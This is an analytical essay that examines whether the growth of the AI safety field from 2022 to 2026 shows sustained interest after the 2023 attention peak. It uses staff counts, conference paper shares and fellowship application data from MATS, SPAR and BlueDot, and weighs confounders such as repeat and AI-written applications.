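The field grew 2.75-fold in three years, from 400 to 1,100 people, or about 40% a year. Most of that growth came from non-technical staff, whose numbers rose fivefold, or about 71% a year. Technical staff only doubled, growing 26% a year.

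McAleese's own growth rates are lower, at 21% a year for technical FTEs and about 30% for non-technical ones. He got them by fitting curves to the years from 2010 to 2025, a much longer period. The 30% is also an odd way to describe the non-technical curve, which is a straight line, because a field that adds the same number of people every year grows by a smaller percentage each year.

The fitted rates have a bigger problem. McAleese didn't know how many people each organization had employed in earlier years, so he used its 2025 staff for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind has 30 technical safety researchers in the 2025 list, and the curve therefore includes 30 from 2010 onwards. McAleese has acknowledged that this makes the early totals too high. (In 2022 he had assumed that each organization grew steadily from zero, which gave a rate of 28%.)

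Because the curves assume constant staffing, the total can change only when an organization opens or closes. A group that grew from 5 people in 2022 to 50 in 2025 is counted as 50 people throughout. The curves therefore can't show whether existing organizations grew or shrank after the attention peak.

We can see the effect by adding up the 2025 staffing of every listed organization that existed by 2022. This gives 680 FTEs (386 technical and 294 non-technical) instead of the 400 McAleese estimated at the time. Growth from 680 to about 1,100 is only 17% a year.

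Existing organizations do seem to have grown, judging by eight estimates that can be compared between the two counts:

| Organization | FTEs, 2022 estimate | FTEs, 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, technical | 10 | 30 |
| OpenAI, technical | 10 | 15 |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | 10 | 20 |
| Open Philanthropy | 5 | 15 |
| Epoch AI, non-technical | 4 | 20 |
| Future of Life Institute | 4 | 10 |
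| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 4 | 25 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 138 |

These figures overstate the growth. A staff member at the Leverhulme Centre, a research institute in Cambridge, told McAleese that perhaps a quarter of its 25 people worked on the risks of very powerful AI. That would be about six people, close to the four he had counted there in 2022. Excluding the centre, the total still rose from 46 to 113.

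Some of the apparent growth also comes from McAleese searching more thoroughly the second time. His 2022 list had 20 technical organizations, and his 2025 list includes 39 that already existed in 2022. Some of these are professors' research groups, whose members he may have counted individually in 2022, but others were probably missing from the first list.

The 40% rate is probably too high, because the 2022 count missed people. The 17% rate is probably too low, because it leaves out growth within existing organizations. The true rate since 2022 is most likely between the two. Kidd's estimate of 25% falls in that range, but it may not be independent evidence, since he and McAleese have shared data.

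### When the new organizations appeared

McAleese's lists also give each organization's founding year, which shows roughly when the growth happened. The table counts active entries in the two lists, and an organization with both technical and non-technical staff can appear twice.

| Founded | Entries | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11 | 136 |
| 2022 | 17 | 158 |
| 2023 | 17 | 224 |
| 2024 | 26 | 179 |
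| 2025, to September | 7 | 35 |

Organizations that opened in 2023 or later employed 438 FTEs by 2025, about 40% of the field. Almost a third of these worked for three government bodies set up in 2023 or 2024: the UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Peters and Hogwood found a similar pattern in American government, where new agencies clustered around the peak of public concern. The AI safety jobs remained when concern fell, so they are evidence that the response of 2023 lasted, but not that people were still as alarmed in 2025.

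The drop in 2025 may partly reflect the timing and method of the count, though people may also have stopped starting new organizations. When a reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* remarked that the technical curves seemed to be flattening, McAleese replied that the year wasn't over. That explains only part of the drop, because seven entries in about nine months is a rate of nine or ten a year, and the year before had 26. A search is also likely to miss organizations that are only a few months old and have hardly any web presence. New organizations start small too, so the 2025 row would look weak even in a good year. Repeating the count in 2026 or later would show whether 2025 was a poor year.

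### Who is missing from the count

Some readers thought McAleese's 2025 estimate was too high, and others thought it was too low. Ben, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, argued that it was too low because it counted only people at AI safety organizations. University researchers may work full-time on safety without using the label. He also thought the estimate missed many Chinese groups, including some with "AI safety" in their names. McAleese had estimated 10 FTEs at Ben's own center, and Ben thought it had about 18.

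McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organizations as a stand-in for the whole field, and said he might add a category for everyone else. The 2022 estimate included about 80 people in such a category. Leaving it out in 2025 makes growth look slower, which partly offsets the effect of the wider search. If we also remove those 80 people from the 2022 count, technical staff at organizations grew from about 220 to 604, or 40% a year instead of 26%.

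About a year and a half after his first estimate, McAleese wrote in a comment on *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* that he suspected academic safety work was growing faster than the organizations. He thought the true total could be much higher than his model predicted. The number of researchers listing "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, an increase of nearly 90% a year. This may overstate the field's growth, because adding a label to a profile is easy and the label became more fashionable over those years.

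The overcounting is mostly at broad institutes. The Leverhulme staff member thought others were probably overcounted too, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies many social effects of AI. McAleese replied that he had guessed what fraction of each institute's staff worked on safety and might have guessed too high. Correcting this would remove tens of FTEs, but including the missing academics and Chinese groups could add hundreds, so the 2025 estimate of 1,100 was probably too low.

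Erwan's estimate of two to three thousand people for October 2026 is more likely to come from counting a wider group than from the field doubling in a year. The people he described as "trying to make AI go well" could include academics and company staff whom McAleese left out. He also gave the number in an interview, not as the result of a count.

### Safety papers at AI conferences

Conference papers can fill part of this gap, since they include work by academics who don't belong to a safety organization. They also provide a figure for every year. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) examined 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on AI and its ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. Silva mainly studied how rarely safety research deals with harm to Black people, but counted the safety papers in the process. The combined figure for 2021 and 2022 below is the total minus the other years.

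| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–22 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

A language model used titles and abstracts to sort papers into four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. It kept uncertain cases as candidates for safety or ethics. This produced 3,172 safety candidates. Another version of the model then assessed how central safety was to each paper. Removing those that mentioned safety only as a side issue left 2,182.

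Silva defined safety narrowly, as research on understanding, aligning or securing highly capable AI systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Work on discrimination and most work on privacy counted as ethics.

To check the labels, Silva ran samples through a model from a different developer. The two models' labels matched 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as a candidate, and 85% of the time on whether its topic was central enough. A human reviewer sided with the original model in 29 of 34 disagreements on the second question. Individual papers may well be misclassified, but errors of this size could not produce a thirteenfold rise in the share.

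However, a change in what AI researchers study could produce some of it. Silva's rules count work on making a model harder to fool as safety if the model is a large language model, but as reliability if it is a simple image classifier. Many researchers switched from image classifiers to chatbots after 2022, and they could have moved into the safety class without becoming any more worried about AI. Three topics account for 72% of the safety papers: how models work inside, how to attack them to find weaknesses, and how to train them to behave as intended. All three are also useful for making better products. Only 28 papers in six years dealt mainly with control, deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risks.

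Safety researchers may also have started sending more of their work to conferences. In the 2024 MATS survey, the most common kind of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum. If the same people later turned their posts into conference papers, the share would rise without anyone entering the field.

The number of safety papers rose 3.6-fold in 2024 and 2.2-fold in 2025, while the number of accepted papers in all fields grew by 37% a year between 2023 and 2025. Safety's share of all papers rose by almost the same amount in both years, about two and a half percentage points.

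These papers appeared well after their authors chose the topic. NeurIPS, the largest of the ten conferences, takes place in December but closes submissions in May, and ICLR takes place in spring but closes submissions the previous autumn. A researcher who turned to safety when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 had about two months to finish a paper for that year's NeurIPS, so ICLR 2024 was a much more realistic target. Most of the 160 papers from 2023 therefore began before the attention peak had much effect, and 2024 was the first year that could show its full impact.

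Work on most of the 2025 papers began in 2024 or early 2025, around the time public concern was lowest, so researchers were evidently still starting plenty of safety projects then. But many of them probably decided to enter the field earlier, since newcomers often take a course and do a fellowship before their first paper. If fewer people decided to enter in late 2024, the effect might not appear until the 2026 conferences, which Silva left out because several had not yet published their papers.

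## What besides interest in safety raises application counts

The number of applications equals the number of applicants times the average number of applications each one sends. Suppose 1,000 people send two applications each to AI safety programs in one year, and 1,500 people send four each a few years later. The number of applicants rises by only half, but applications triple, from 2,000 to 6,000, because each person sends twice as many.

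Applications also rose on Freelancer.com, a website where workers bid for short jobs. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) compared applications for small coding jobs there before and after the release of ChatGPT. The total rose by 80%, from about 957,000 to 1,723,000, even though the second period was three months shorter. The number of applicants rose by 46% and the number of applications per person by 23%, which together account for the 80% rise.

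The equation works a little differently for a single program. Hardly anyone applies twice in the same MATS round, so the count for a round is nearly a count of people. But if everyone interested in AI safety applied to twice as many programs, more of them would apply to MATS, and its count would rise even if the number of interested people stayed the same. Nobody has published the number of people who apply to programs across the whole field.

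### Repeat and parallel applications

In MATS's cohort 10, for summer 2026, about 570 applicants had applied to an earlier cohort and 1,633 had not. MATS has not published the same split for earlier cohorts, but we can still set a limit on how much repeat applicants added. Cohort 6, two years earlier, had 1,184 applications. If all of those came from first-time applicants, the number of first-timers grew by 38% in two years, while total applications grew by 87%. Some of cohort 6 must have applied before, so the true gap is smaller. (Both growth rates benefit from the easier form in 2026.)

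At MATS, mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants as candidates for a place, compared with 6.2% of first-timers, mostly because returning applicants were more likely to pass the earlier stages. The growth in applications there therefore doesn't seem to come mostly from the same weak candidates reapplying. A familiar argument about hiring says this could happen because strong candidates soon find a job and stop applying, while weak ones keep applying everywhere.

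Repeat applications make the number of interested people look larger than it is. But someone who applies again after a rejection has not lost interest, so these applications are still informative about habituation.

Parallel applications, which one person sends to several programs or projects at about the same time, are harder to measure. SPAR, the part-time remote program, actively encourages them. SPAR's *Advice for applying* tells people to apply to lots of projects and gives the results from fall 2025:

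| Project applications sent | Share of applicants accepted to any project |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | 13% |
| 3–5 | 20% |
| 6–10 | 33% |

People who send more applications may also be stronger or keener candidates, but anyone reading these figures has a good reason to send more. The most popular project that fall received 249 applications and the least popular received five.

If SPAR published a total, it would matter a lot whether it counted people or applications. The blogger yeedrag, who got into that round, put its acceptance rate at around 18%, which implies roughly 1,700 applicants for about 300 places. If each applicant chose three projects on average, SPAR could truthfully report either 1,700 applicants or about 5,000 applications.

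yeedrag also recorded the time spent on applications to seven programs, about 60 hours in all. The MATS application took 17 hours before any tests. The first stage of each of five others took only one to three hours, because the answers were mostly copies of the ones for MATS. Astra, another full-time fellowship, accepted the same references and the same coding score. After finishing one demanding application, a person can therefore send several more cheaply, and each program counts that person once. Still, 60 hours is a lot of time for someone with only a passing interest.

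We can't infer the average from one blogger's record. About a fifth of the alumni of nine fellowships had done more than one, and the overlap among applicants is presumably larger, since most applications fail. It has probably grown too, because there are more programs to apply to. Rejection letters also encourage repeat applications; in a collection of letters from about 20 organizations, nearly all invited the reader to apply again. If the typical person applied to two programs in 2023 and three in 2026, the same number of people would have sent each program 50% more applications on average, unless new programs took a share of them.

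Rejection can also reduce the number of applications while interest stays the same. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* is a first-person account by someone who spent about seven months of 2025 mainly applying for safety jobs and fellowships, saw competition rising fast, and gave up on applying. The post's advice to others with enough savings is to stop applying too and offer free help to existing projects. People who follow this advice are no longer counted as applicants, even though they work on AI safety more than before.

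### AI-written applications

A language model can write a cover letter or answer an essay question in seconds, and people have been sending more job applications of every kind. Job seekers sent an average of 45 a month in May 2025, up from 22 in 2024, according to figures from the employment platform Simplify (cited in Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). Recruiters now handle about 291 applications per hire, compared with about 100 in early 2021 (Walker, 2026, *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*). That ratio also rises when companies hire fewer people, so AI explains at most part of the increase.

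*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) cites a 2025 LinkedIn report that job applications had risen by 45% in a year. Completed applications to MATS's winter program rose by 48% between October 2024 and October 2025, about as fast as job applications in general. The comparison is a little unfair to MATS, because people can apply for some jobs on LinkedIn in a minute or so, while a MATS application took hours, and anything that makes applying easier should affect LinkedIn more. Even so, growth of this size in 2025 doesn't by itself show that interest in AI safety was rising.

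AI also makes a completed application weaker evidence of commitment. Cui and colleagues studied a tool that Freelancer.com launched in April 2023, which writes a cover letter for a particular job with one click. About 65% of workers with access tried it, and they sent most of the letters with little or no editing. Before the launch, employers were more likely to contact workers whose letters closely matched the job description. That correlation fell by about half afterwards.

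Galdin and Silbert found something similar on the same site. The average proposal grew from 89 words to 111, but the average time a worker spent on one fell from about 88 seconds to 65.

An applicant could answer MATS's questions with much less effort in 2025 than in 2023, even where the questions were equally hard, so a completed application from 2025 is slightly weaker evidence of interest in safety than one from 2023.

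MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detection program flagged at least one answer from 772 of the 2,104 applicants to cohort 10, or 37%. Such programs make mistakes, particularly with people who write in a second language and use AI to polish their English. The program flagged about half of the answers to questions about technical governance, the highest share, and 22% of applicants' explanations of their views on AI risks. Mentors ranked 5.1% of the applicants whose explanation was flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose explanation appeared human.

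Without the 772 flagged applicants, cohort 10 would have had about 1,440 applications, almost exactly as many as the summer before. AI writing could explain at most those 772, and the real effect must be a good deal smaller, because many of these people would have applied anyway and applicants in 2025 could use AI too. MATS has published no such figures for earlier cohorts, so we can't tell whether AI writing had become more common.

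The timing also rules out AI-written applications as the main cause of the biggest jump. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were both available in autumn 2023, when MATS received slightly fewer applications than it had in the spring. Applications then nearly tripled by April 2024. Applications per job seeker at Simplify rose sharply later, between 2024 and 2025, when growth in MATS's summer applications had slowed to 23%. People may have taken a while to start using AI for applications, but it is hard to see why would-be safety researchers would have started suddenly in the winter of 2023–24.

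### A weak market for junior jobs

People also send more applications when jobs are scarce. According to Burleigh, the United States had 7.08 million open jobs in August 2026, the fewest in five months, and monthly hiring was near a ten-year low, excluding the pandemic. These figures cover the whole economy, but for junior software engineers and researchers, AI tools can also do some of the work that employers used to give them. Someone who would have taken a software job in 2022 might apply to a fellowship in 2026 because it pays and looks good on a résumé.

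Some of the growth in MATS applicants with advanced degrees may have come from people who were having trouble finding jobs. In Simplify's figures, master's students sent 32 to 60 job applications a month, while bachelor's students sent 15 to 38.

If unemployed graduates had driven the growth in applications, the share of applicants who were still students should have fallen. MATS reports that this share stayed within a fairly narrow range. This is only modest evidence against the explanation, because MATS didn't publish the percentages alongside that statement, and students who expect to graduate into a bad job market have a reason to apply early.

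A three-month fellowship is also a poor substitute for a permanent job, at least for people who need a steady income. Bad job prospects elsewhere would make people more willing to try AI safety, but they would also make other fellowships and degree programs more attractive. The figures on weak hiring are from 2026, so they can't explain the jump in early 2024.

### Pay, prestige and jobs at AI companies

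Most of the full-time fellowships pay, and some can lead to well-paid jobs at AI companies. One new Anthropic fellow reported in late 2025 that the company had chosen 32 people from over 2,000 applications. Anthropic has hired more than a third of its past fellows, so anyone who wants to work there has good reason to apply, whatever they think of AI risk.

Pay doesn't seem to explain the early growth at MATS. MATS reduced its stipend for winter 2023–24, and applications nearly tripled in the following round. SPAR pays no stipend, yet its roughly 1,700 applicants in fall 2025 outnumbered the 1,296 people who completed a MATS application at about the same time. This shows that a program can attract many applicants without paying them, though pay may still matter, since SPAR is easier to combine with a job or a degree. The large stipend increases came later and may have contributed more to growth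 in 2026.

Prestige is harder to dismiss because it also attracts people to unpaid programs. When MATS surveyed alumni about how the program had helped them, 32 mentioned research skills, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, and 24 mentioned professional connections. These benefits aren't necessarily why they applied, but later applicants can see how the program helped earlier ones.

About eight MATS alumni work in safety for each one who works on capabilities. This is some evidence that fellows are really interested in safety, because if most of them mainly wanted money and status, we might expect many to go into capabilities work. But a job on a big AI company's safety team can satisfy both motives. The ratio also covers only people who got into MATS, who may care more about safety than the average applicant.

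### More advertising and wider scope

Early on, MATS said it relied on the AI safety community to reach experienced researchers, doubted that this was working, and might change its approach. A program that starts advertising outside the community can reach people who would have been interested years earlier if they had heard of it. Applications then rise because more of the interested people apply. Advertising also attracts people with no previous interest, who probably account for much of GovAI's 2024 jump in applications.

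Widening a program's subject has a similar effect. MATS added governance mentors and, after its winter 2023–24 program, planned to make interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, less dominant. By summer 2026 it offered tracks in policy and strategy, technical governance, theory and computing infrastructure as well as empirical research. Its full name also changed, from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars to Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security.

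Wider scope explains a modest part of MATS's growth since summer 2023. In cohort 10, three quarters of applicants chose the empirical track, perhaps along with others. So at most a quarter, or about 550 people, applied only to other tracks, and some of them wanted to do theory, which MATS had offered from the start. The other 1,650 or so are still more than three times the summer 2023 total.

An application from a policy student should count as a sign of interest in AI safety if the student wants to prevent serious harm from AI. But we can't conclude that such students are new to the subject, since they had no track to apply to before.

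### The dispute over motives at MATS

If many of these causes are at work, we should expect more applicants to have little interest in the dangers of AI. In late 2025, this worry led Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, to criticize Ryan Kidd's claim that MATS's standards had risen. Habryka thought the typical fellow had obviously been getting worse for several cohorts. He wrote that by the end of a MATS program, half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk.

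Habryka based his estimate on conversations with fellows, not on a count. He blamed the program's prestige, and expected people who wanted highly paid jobs to learn to look like good candidates.

Kidd replied that the claim about half the fellows was wrong in his experience, and cited mentors' ratings, coding scores and jobs after the program. But he agreed that mentors increasingly wanted people who could carry out research, and that fellows now probably spent more time on experiments and less on reading about AI strategy. He thought this was good.

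MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* later published the mentors' ratings, which allows a partial check:

| Cohort | Average rating out of 10 | Fellows rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.20 | 22% |
| 7 | 7.34 | 33% |
| 8 | 7.16 | 25% |
| 9 | 7.52 | 40% |

Cohort 9 hadn't started when Kidd replied. The average rating hardly changed across the three cohorts before it, so these ratings support neither a steady improvement nor a decline. Kidd may have had earlier cohorts in mind too. The coding scores are weak evidence, since MATS found that they don't predict mentors' ratings. Good jobs after the program show that employers valued the fellows, but not why the fellows had applied.

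The ratings partly cover what Habryka was worried about. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, they average scores for skill in the subject, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the program's mission. But these four scores tend to rise and fall together, and MATS found that a single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation. A mentor pleased with a fellow's experiments may therefore also give high marks for commitment.

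One fellow who took part in MATS in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 partly agreed with Habryka. The fellow said some people in the later cohort didn't seem to have thought much about existential risk, but most were very concerned about it, and a "significant minority" had preordered a new book on the subject. The fellow also remembered that people intensely focused on the risk were the exception in both cohorts. MATS required an introductory course in 2023 but not in 2025, so later fellows might be worse at explaining the arguments simply because they didn't have to study them beforehand.

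A growing number of newcomers could produce the same impression. People who had cared about AI safety for years could apply to the first few cohorts, and later cohorts would then contain more people who had discovered the subject recently. A fellow who can't explain the case for existential risk may also still be interested in safety, but care mainly about misuse or about making systems more secure. But if Habryka's estimate is even roughly right, we can't assume that everyone who applies to a safety fellowship does so because of the danger.

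No published survey asks applicants to several cohorts why they applied. The closest thing is a cohort 10 application question that asked people to rank AI risks. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* explains that answers were scored from 0 to 100 by how well they matched a reference ranking, with an average of about 69. Mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of scores and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Selection thus favors people who think about the risks as MATS does, or who have worked out which answers MATS prefers.

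This score exists for only one cohort, so it can't show a trend. MATS reviewers also graded applicants' safety motivation from cohort 8 onwards. If reviewers kept the same standards, publishing the average grade for each cohort would show whether they saw motivation decline as applications grew.

### Which causes could explain the most growth

The table ranks the causes by how much of the growth since 2023 each could plausibly explain. The ranking is a judgment, since only some of the effects have a measurable upper limit. It also differs between programs, and for MATS alone, repeat and parallel applications probably come first.

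| Cause | How much it could explain | When it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising and wider scope | Thousands of applications at GovAI; for scope alone, at most a quarter of MATS's cohort 10 | From 2024 |
| Repeat and parallel applications | For repeats, about a quarter of cohort 10; for parallel applications, possibly more | Increasingly, as programs multiply |
| AI-written applications | At most about a third of cohort 10, and probably much less | 2025 and 2026 |
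| Pay, prestige and company jobs | Unknown; probably most at Anthropic and other programs with high pay | 2025 and 2026 |
| Weak job market | Unknown, but too late for the jump of early 2024 | 2025 and 2026 |

None of these causes could explain MATS's growth alone, but several together might. Applications for its summer program rose from 461 in 2023 to 1,454 in 2025. If a quarter of the 2025 applicants had applied before, and none of the 2023 applicants had, about 1,090 of the 2025 applicants were new. If people were also applying to 1.5 times as many programs as in 2023, the number comparable to 2023's falls to about 730. If AI writing and the job market accounted for a fifth of those, about 580 remain, which is still 26% more than in 2023. Removing another quarter for advertising and wider scope would eliminate the growth.

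All of these assumptions shift the estimate in the same direction, and they overlap, since a returning applicant may also use AI. The true growth in the number of interested people is therefore likely well above zero and well below threefold.

ARENA's application counts are probably the least affected by factors other than interest in safety, because its size and advertising stayed steady and it doesn't offer months of pay or a direct route into one company. The counts for MATS's last two winter rounds come next, because applicants for both had to answer mentors' questions. AI-written applications, people applying to several programs at once, and the job market could still have raised both programs' counts.

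Counts of people who finish a course or start a safety job avoid most of these problems, because people can't easily use a chatbot to get through five group discussions, and hardly anyone holds two full-time jobs. But these counts still depend on how many course places and jobs there are.

The number of different people who apply to at least one safety program each year is not yet known. Organizers in the field are working on a shared database of applicants that could provide it.

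## How far growth counts against habituation

Most counts of newcomers to AI safety rose between 2023 and 2025, and some of the rise probably came from more people being interested. It is tempting to conclude that people have not got used to AI releases. The argument would go like this:

1. If people had got used to AI releases after 2023, fewer newcomers would have tried to enter safety work.
2. More newcomers tried to enter.
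3. So interest in safety work did not fade, and people did not get used to the releases.

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. Kidd (2025), in *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes*, came fairly close when he noted that applications to MATS had been increasing by 70% a year and asked whether this was the growth rate of AI safety. Two days later he added that applications to BlueDot had been growing 4.7-fold a year. Kidd was asking about the size of the field and did not mention habituation, but his figures show how hard it is to infer interest from applications. The field can't have been growing by both 70% and 370% a year, and BlueDot had just begun running courses every month, which may explain some of the growth in its applications.

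The second step is the best supported. MATS counted 1,633 first-time applicants for summer 2026, more than the total number of applicants to any earlier cohort. Repeat applicants therefore can't explain that year's record, although the shorter application form could. First-time applicants to MATS also aren't always new to AI safety, since many will have taken a course or tried other programs first.

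The first step is much weaker. It uses the number of applicants to measure how strongly each person responds. It also assumes that AI releases are what bring people into the field, and that people apply soon after a release moves them.

### Growth when every individual habituates

The number of applicants can rise while each person's response weakens, as a simple model shows. Suppose that each AI release reaches some people who had paid no attention to AI before, and that one in 1,000 of them applies to a safety program. They all habituate quickly, so one in 2,000 of them applies at the next release and one in 4,000 at the one after that.

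| Audience | Release | New people reached | Applications from new people | Applications from people reached earlier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | First | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Growing | Second | 1,500,000 | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Growing | Third | 2,250,000 | 2,250 | 1,000 | 3,250 |
| Drying up | First | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Drying up | Second | 200,000 | 200 | 500 | 700 |
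| Drying up | Third | 200,000 | 200 | 350 | 550 |

Applications more than triple when the audience is growing, even though each person's response halves every time they hear about AI. With the same halving but few new people hearing about AI, applications fall by almost half.

In both cases, each total equals the applications from new people plus half of the previous total. Applications therefore rise whenever new people send more than half as many applications as everyone sent last time. This can happen even if the number of new people stays the same. If every release reaches one million new people, applications go from 1,000 to 1,500, 1,750 and 1,875, approaching 2,000.

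A smaller audience that never habituates could produce the same totals. If everyone kept applying at the original rate of one in 1,000, an audience that grew from one million people to two million and then to 3.25 million would also produce 1,000, 2,000 and 3,250 applications. To tell the two cases apart, someone would need to know how many people had heard about AI, which is 4.75 million with habituation and 3.25 million without it.

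This model is simplified in several ways. People who get a job in the field stop applying to fellowships, and some releases are much more striking than others. People who hear about AI risk late may also be less inclined to act on it than those who went looking for it early. In that case, programs would need to reach even more new people to keep applications growing.

AI safety has probably been reaching many new people. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose by 21 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, which is more than 50 million adults. That figure covers AI in general, but the audience for AI safety also had plenty of room to grow. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that only 39% of the AI researchers whom Vael Gates interviewed in early 2022 had heard of AI alignment. The share is probably much higher now, and everyone who has learned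 of it since then was new to the audience. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* says that podcasts, videos and the scenario *AI 2027* reach large audiences and are often someone's first introduction to the subject.

The audience has also spread beyond students and researchers. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people who run or recruit for its organizations. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in areas such as law, government and health care, and at least three had left stable, well-paid jobs. Five interviewees said public discussion of AI risk was reaching professionals far outside the existing community. Most of the professionals had come forward after reading a previous article by the same authors, so they are not a random sample. Interviewees also mentioned job losses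 in government, nonprofits and big technology companies, which would lead people to look for new work whatever they thought of AI. Still, a lawyer who first takes AI risk seriously in 2025 is responding for the first time, so we can't infer from such cases whether the students of 2023 are still responding.

To find out whether individuals habituate, someone would have to follow the same people over several releases. BlueDot came closest when it checked on the people it had accepted in 2022. Many had moved into safety work, but they could have felt less at each release and still carried on with plans they had already made.

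Repeat applications to MATS could provide a second test. If people rejected in 2025 reapplied less often than people rejected in 2023, individual interest might be wearing off. But MATS asks applicants only whether they have applied before, and doesn't know which earlier cohort they applied to.

Some individual stories also describe concern growing with repetition. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), includes an account of Adam, who joined a reading group at Harvard. He "became increasingly convinced the problem was urgent as language models kept getting smarter", took part in MATS, and took time off from his degree to keep working. This is closer to sensitization than to habituation. But the grantmaker collected stories from people who are now doing work she admires, so they would not include people who got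 bored and left.

### What first drew people in

If releases don't bring people into the field, a rise or fall in newcomers shows little about habituation to releases. The most useful evidence on whether releases bring people in would be a survey of when newcomers first came across AI safety and what led them to it.

Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people in 2023 who were working on catastrophic risks, mostly from AI, or seemed likely to. It asked them to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* lists the commonest answers:

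| Influence | Share naming it in their top four |
|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 5% |
| MATS | 2% |
| BlueDot's online course | 2% |

No AI system appears on the published list of influences, although the list includes influences named by as few as five people. So the field may have recruited mostly through groups, events and books rather than through model releases. Growth would then depend on the number of groups and events, and people could lose interest in new models without recruitment falling.

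However, most of these people had probably started their careers before ChatGPT came out, so the survey can't show what drew in the newcomers of 2024 and 2025. It also asked about careers, not about what had first worried people. A student might join a university group because GPT-4 frightened them and later remember only the group. Coefficient Giving ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants, and it reports that 60% of respondents named a program or organization that its team was funding.

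The way a survey finds its respondents can also determine its results. In a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights*, someone who had worked on a survey by the nonprofit AI Safety Support said they had shared that survey as widely as they could. From the timing of the responses, they thought about half came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. If the survey had asked how people discovered AI safety, the results would have made YouTube look very important.

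MATS has better data. It asked everyone who applied for summer 2026 how long they had been engaged with AI safety, and got usable answers from 1,235 of the 2,203 applicants. It found only a weak link between longer engagement and being ranked by mentors, but did not publish the breakdown that matters here, which is how many applicants had been engaged for six months, two years or five.

That breakdown would help a good deal. The deadline was in January 2026, so anyone who first engaged in the spring of 2023 would have answered a little under three years. Many answers around that point would suggest that MATS was still drawing on the attention peak, while many below one year would suggest that newer events were bringing people in. But one cohort would not be enough, because recent arrivals are likely to be overrepresented in any cohort, as many earlier arrivals have already found a place or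 given up. Also, 44% of applicants gave no usable answer, and they may include many who had no engagement to report.

### Applicants in 2025 may have been responding to 2023

Turning an interest in AI safety into an application takes time. Marius Hobbhahn, for instance, received a copy of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of AI, in his first week of university in 2015. He studied cognitive science, computer science and machine learning, and started doing some safety research in 2022, seven years after receiving the book. He joined MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research.

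Most people are faster, especially now that a course can take five days. But even experienced professionals can take a long time. Most of those interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had spent hundreds of hours on courses, applications and conferences, and one had gone through eight hiring stages over eight months for a single job.

Delays like these can hide a fall in interest for a year or two. Suppose 500 people a year became interested before 2023, and 3,000 did in 2023. Suppose also that 20% of each year's group apply in the same year, 50% in the next year and 30% in the year after that.

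| Year | People who become interested | People who apply |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 500 | 500 |
| 2023 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 2024 | 1,500 | 1,950 |
| 2025 | 1,000 | 1,850 |
| 2026 | 1,000 | 1,150 |

In this invented example, the number of newly interested people halves in 2024 and falls again in 2025, but applications almost double in 2024 and hardly drop in 2025. Anyone looking only at applications would not notice the decline in new interest until 2026.

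Most of the rise in 2024, and some of the applications in 2025, could be a delayed response to the attention peak. MATS applications had already grown about fivefold in the year to May 2023, but another big jump came about a year after GPT-4, and growth was slower in 2025 than in 2024.

The delay explains less of the growth as time goes on. By 2026, most people who decided to act because of GPT-4 should already have applied somewhere, so applications should have fallen if nobody had replaced them. Instead, enrolment at BlueDot roughly doubled that year. Its courses come early in the pipeline, where delays are short, so they indicate recent interest better than fellowships do. However, more money and more frequent courses also raised enrolment. MATS's figures for summer 2026 are inconclusive because MATS changed its application form.

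The explanation could still hold if the delay were longer. Someone who began a doctorate in 2021 and read about GPT-4 partway through might not have been free until 2025 or 2026. The number of MATS applicants with doctoral-level education did grow quickly in 2025, which is consistent with this. But people delayed this long are unlikely to make up most of the applicants.

### Application windows and AI releases

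If releases quickly prompt people to apply, applications should be higher in rounds that follow a striking release. The table lists MATS's rounds alongside some of the best-known releases of the time.

| MATS applications closed | Releases during the application window or in the two months or so before it | Change on same season a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2023 | GPT-4 (March) | about fivefold |
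| 17 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (November) | – |
| 7 April 2024 | Claude 3 (March) | +157% |
| 6 October 2024 | o1-preview (September) | +105% |
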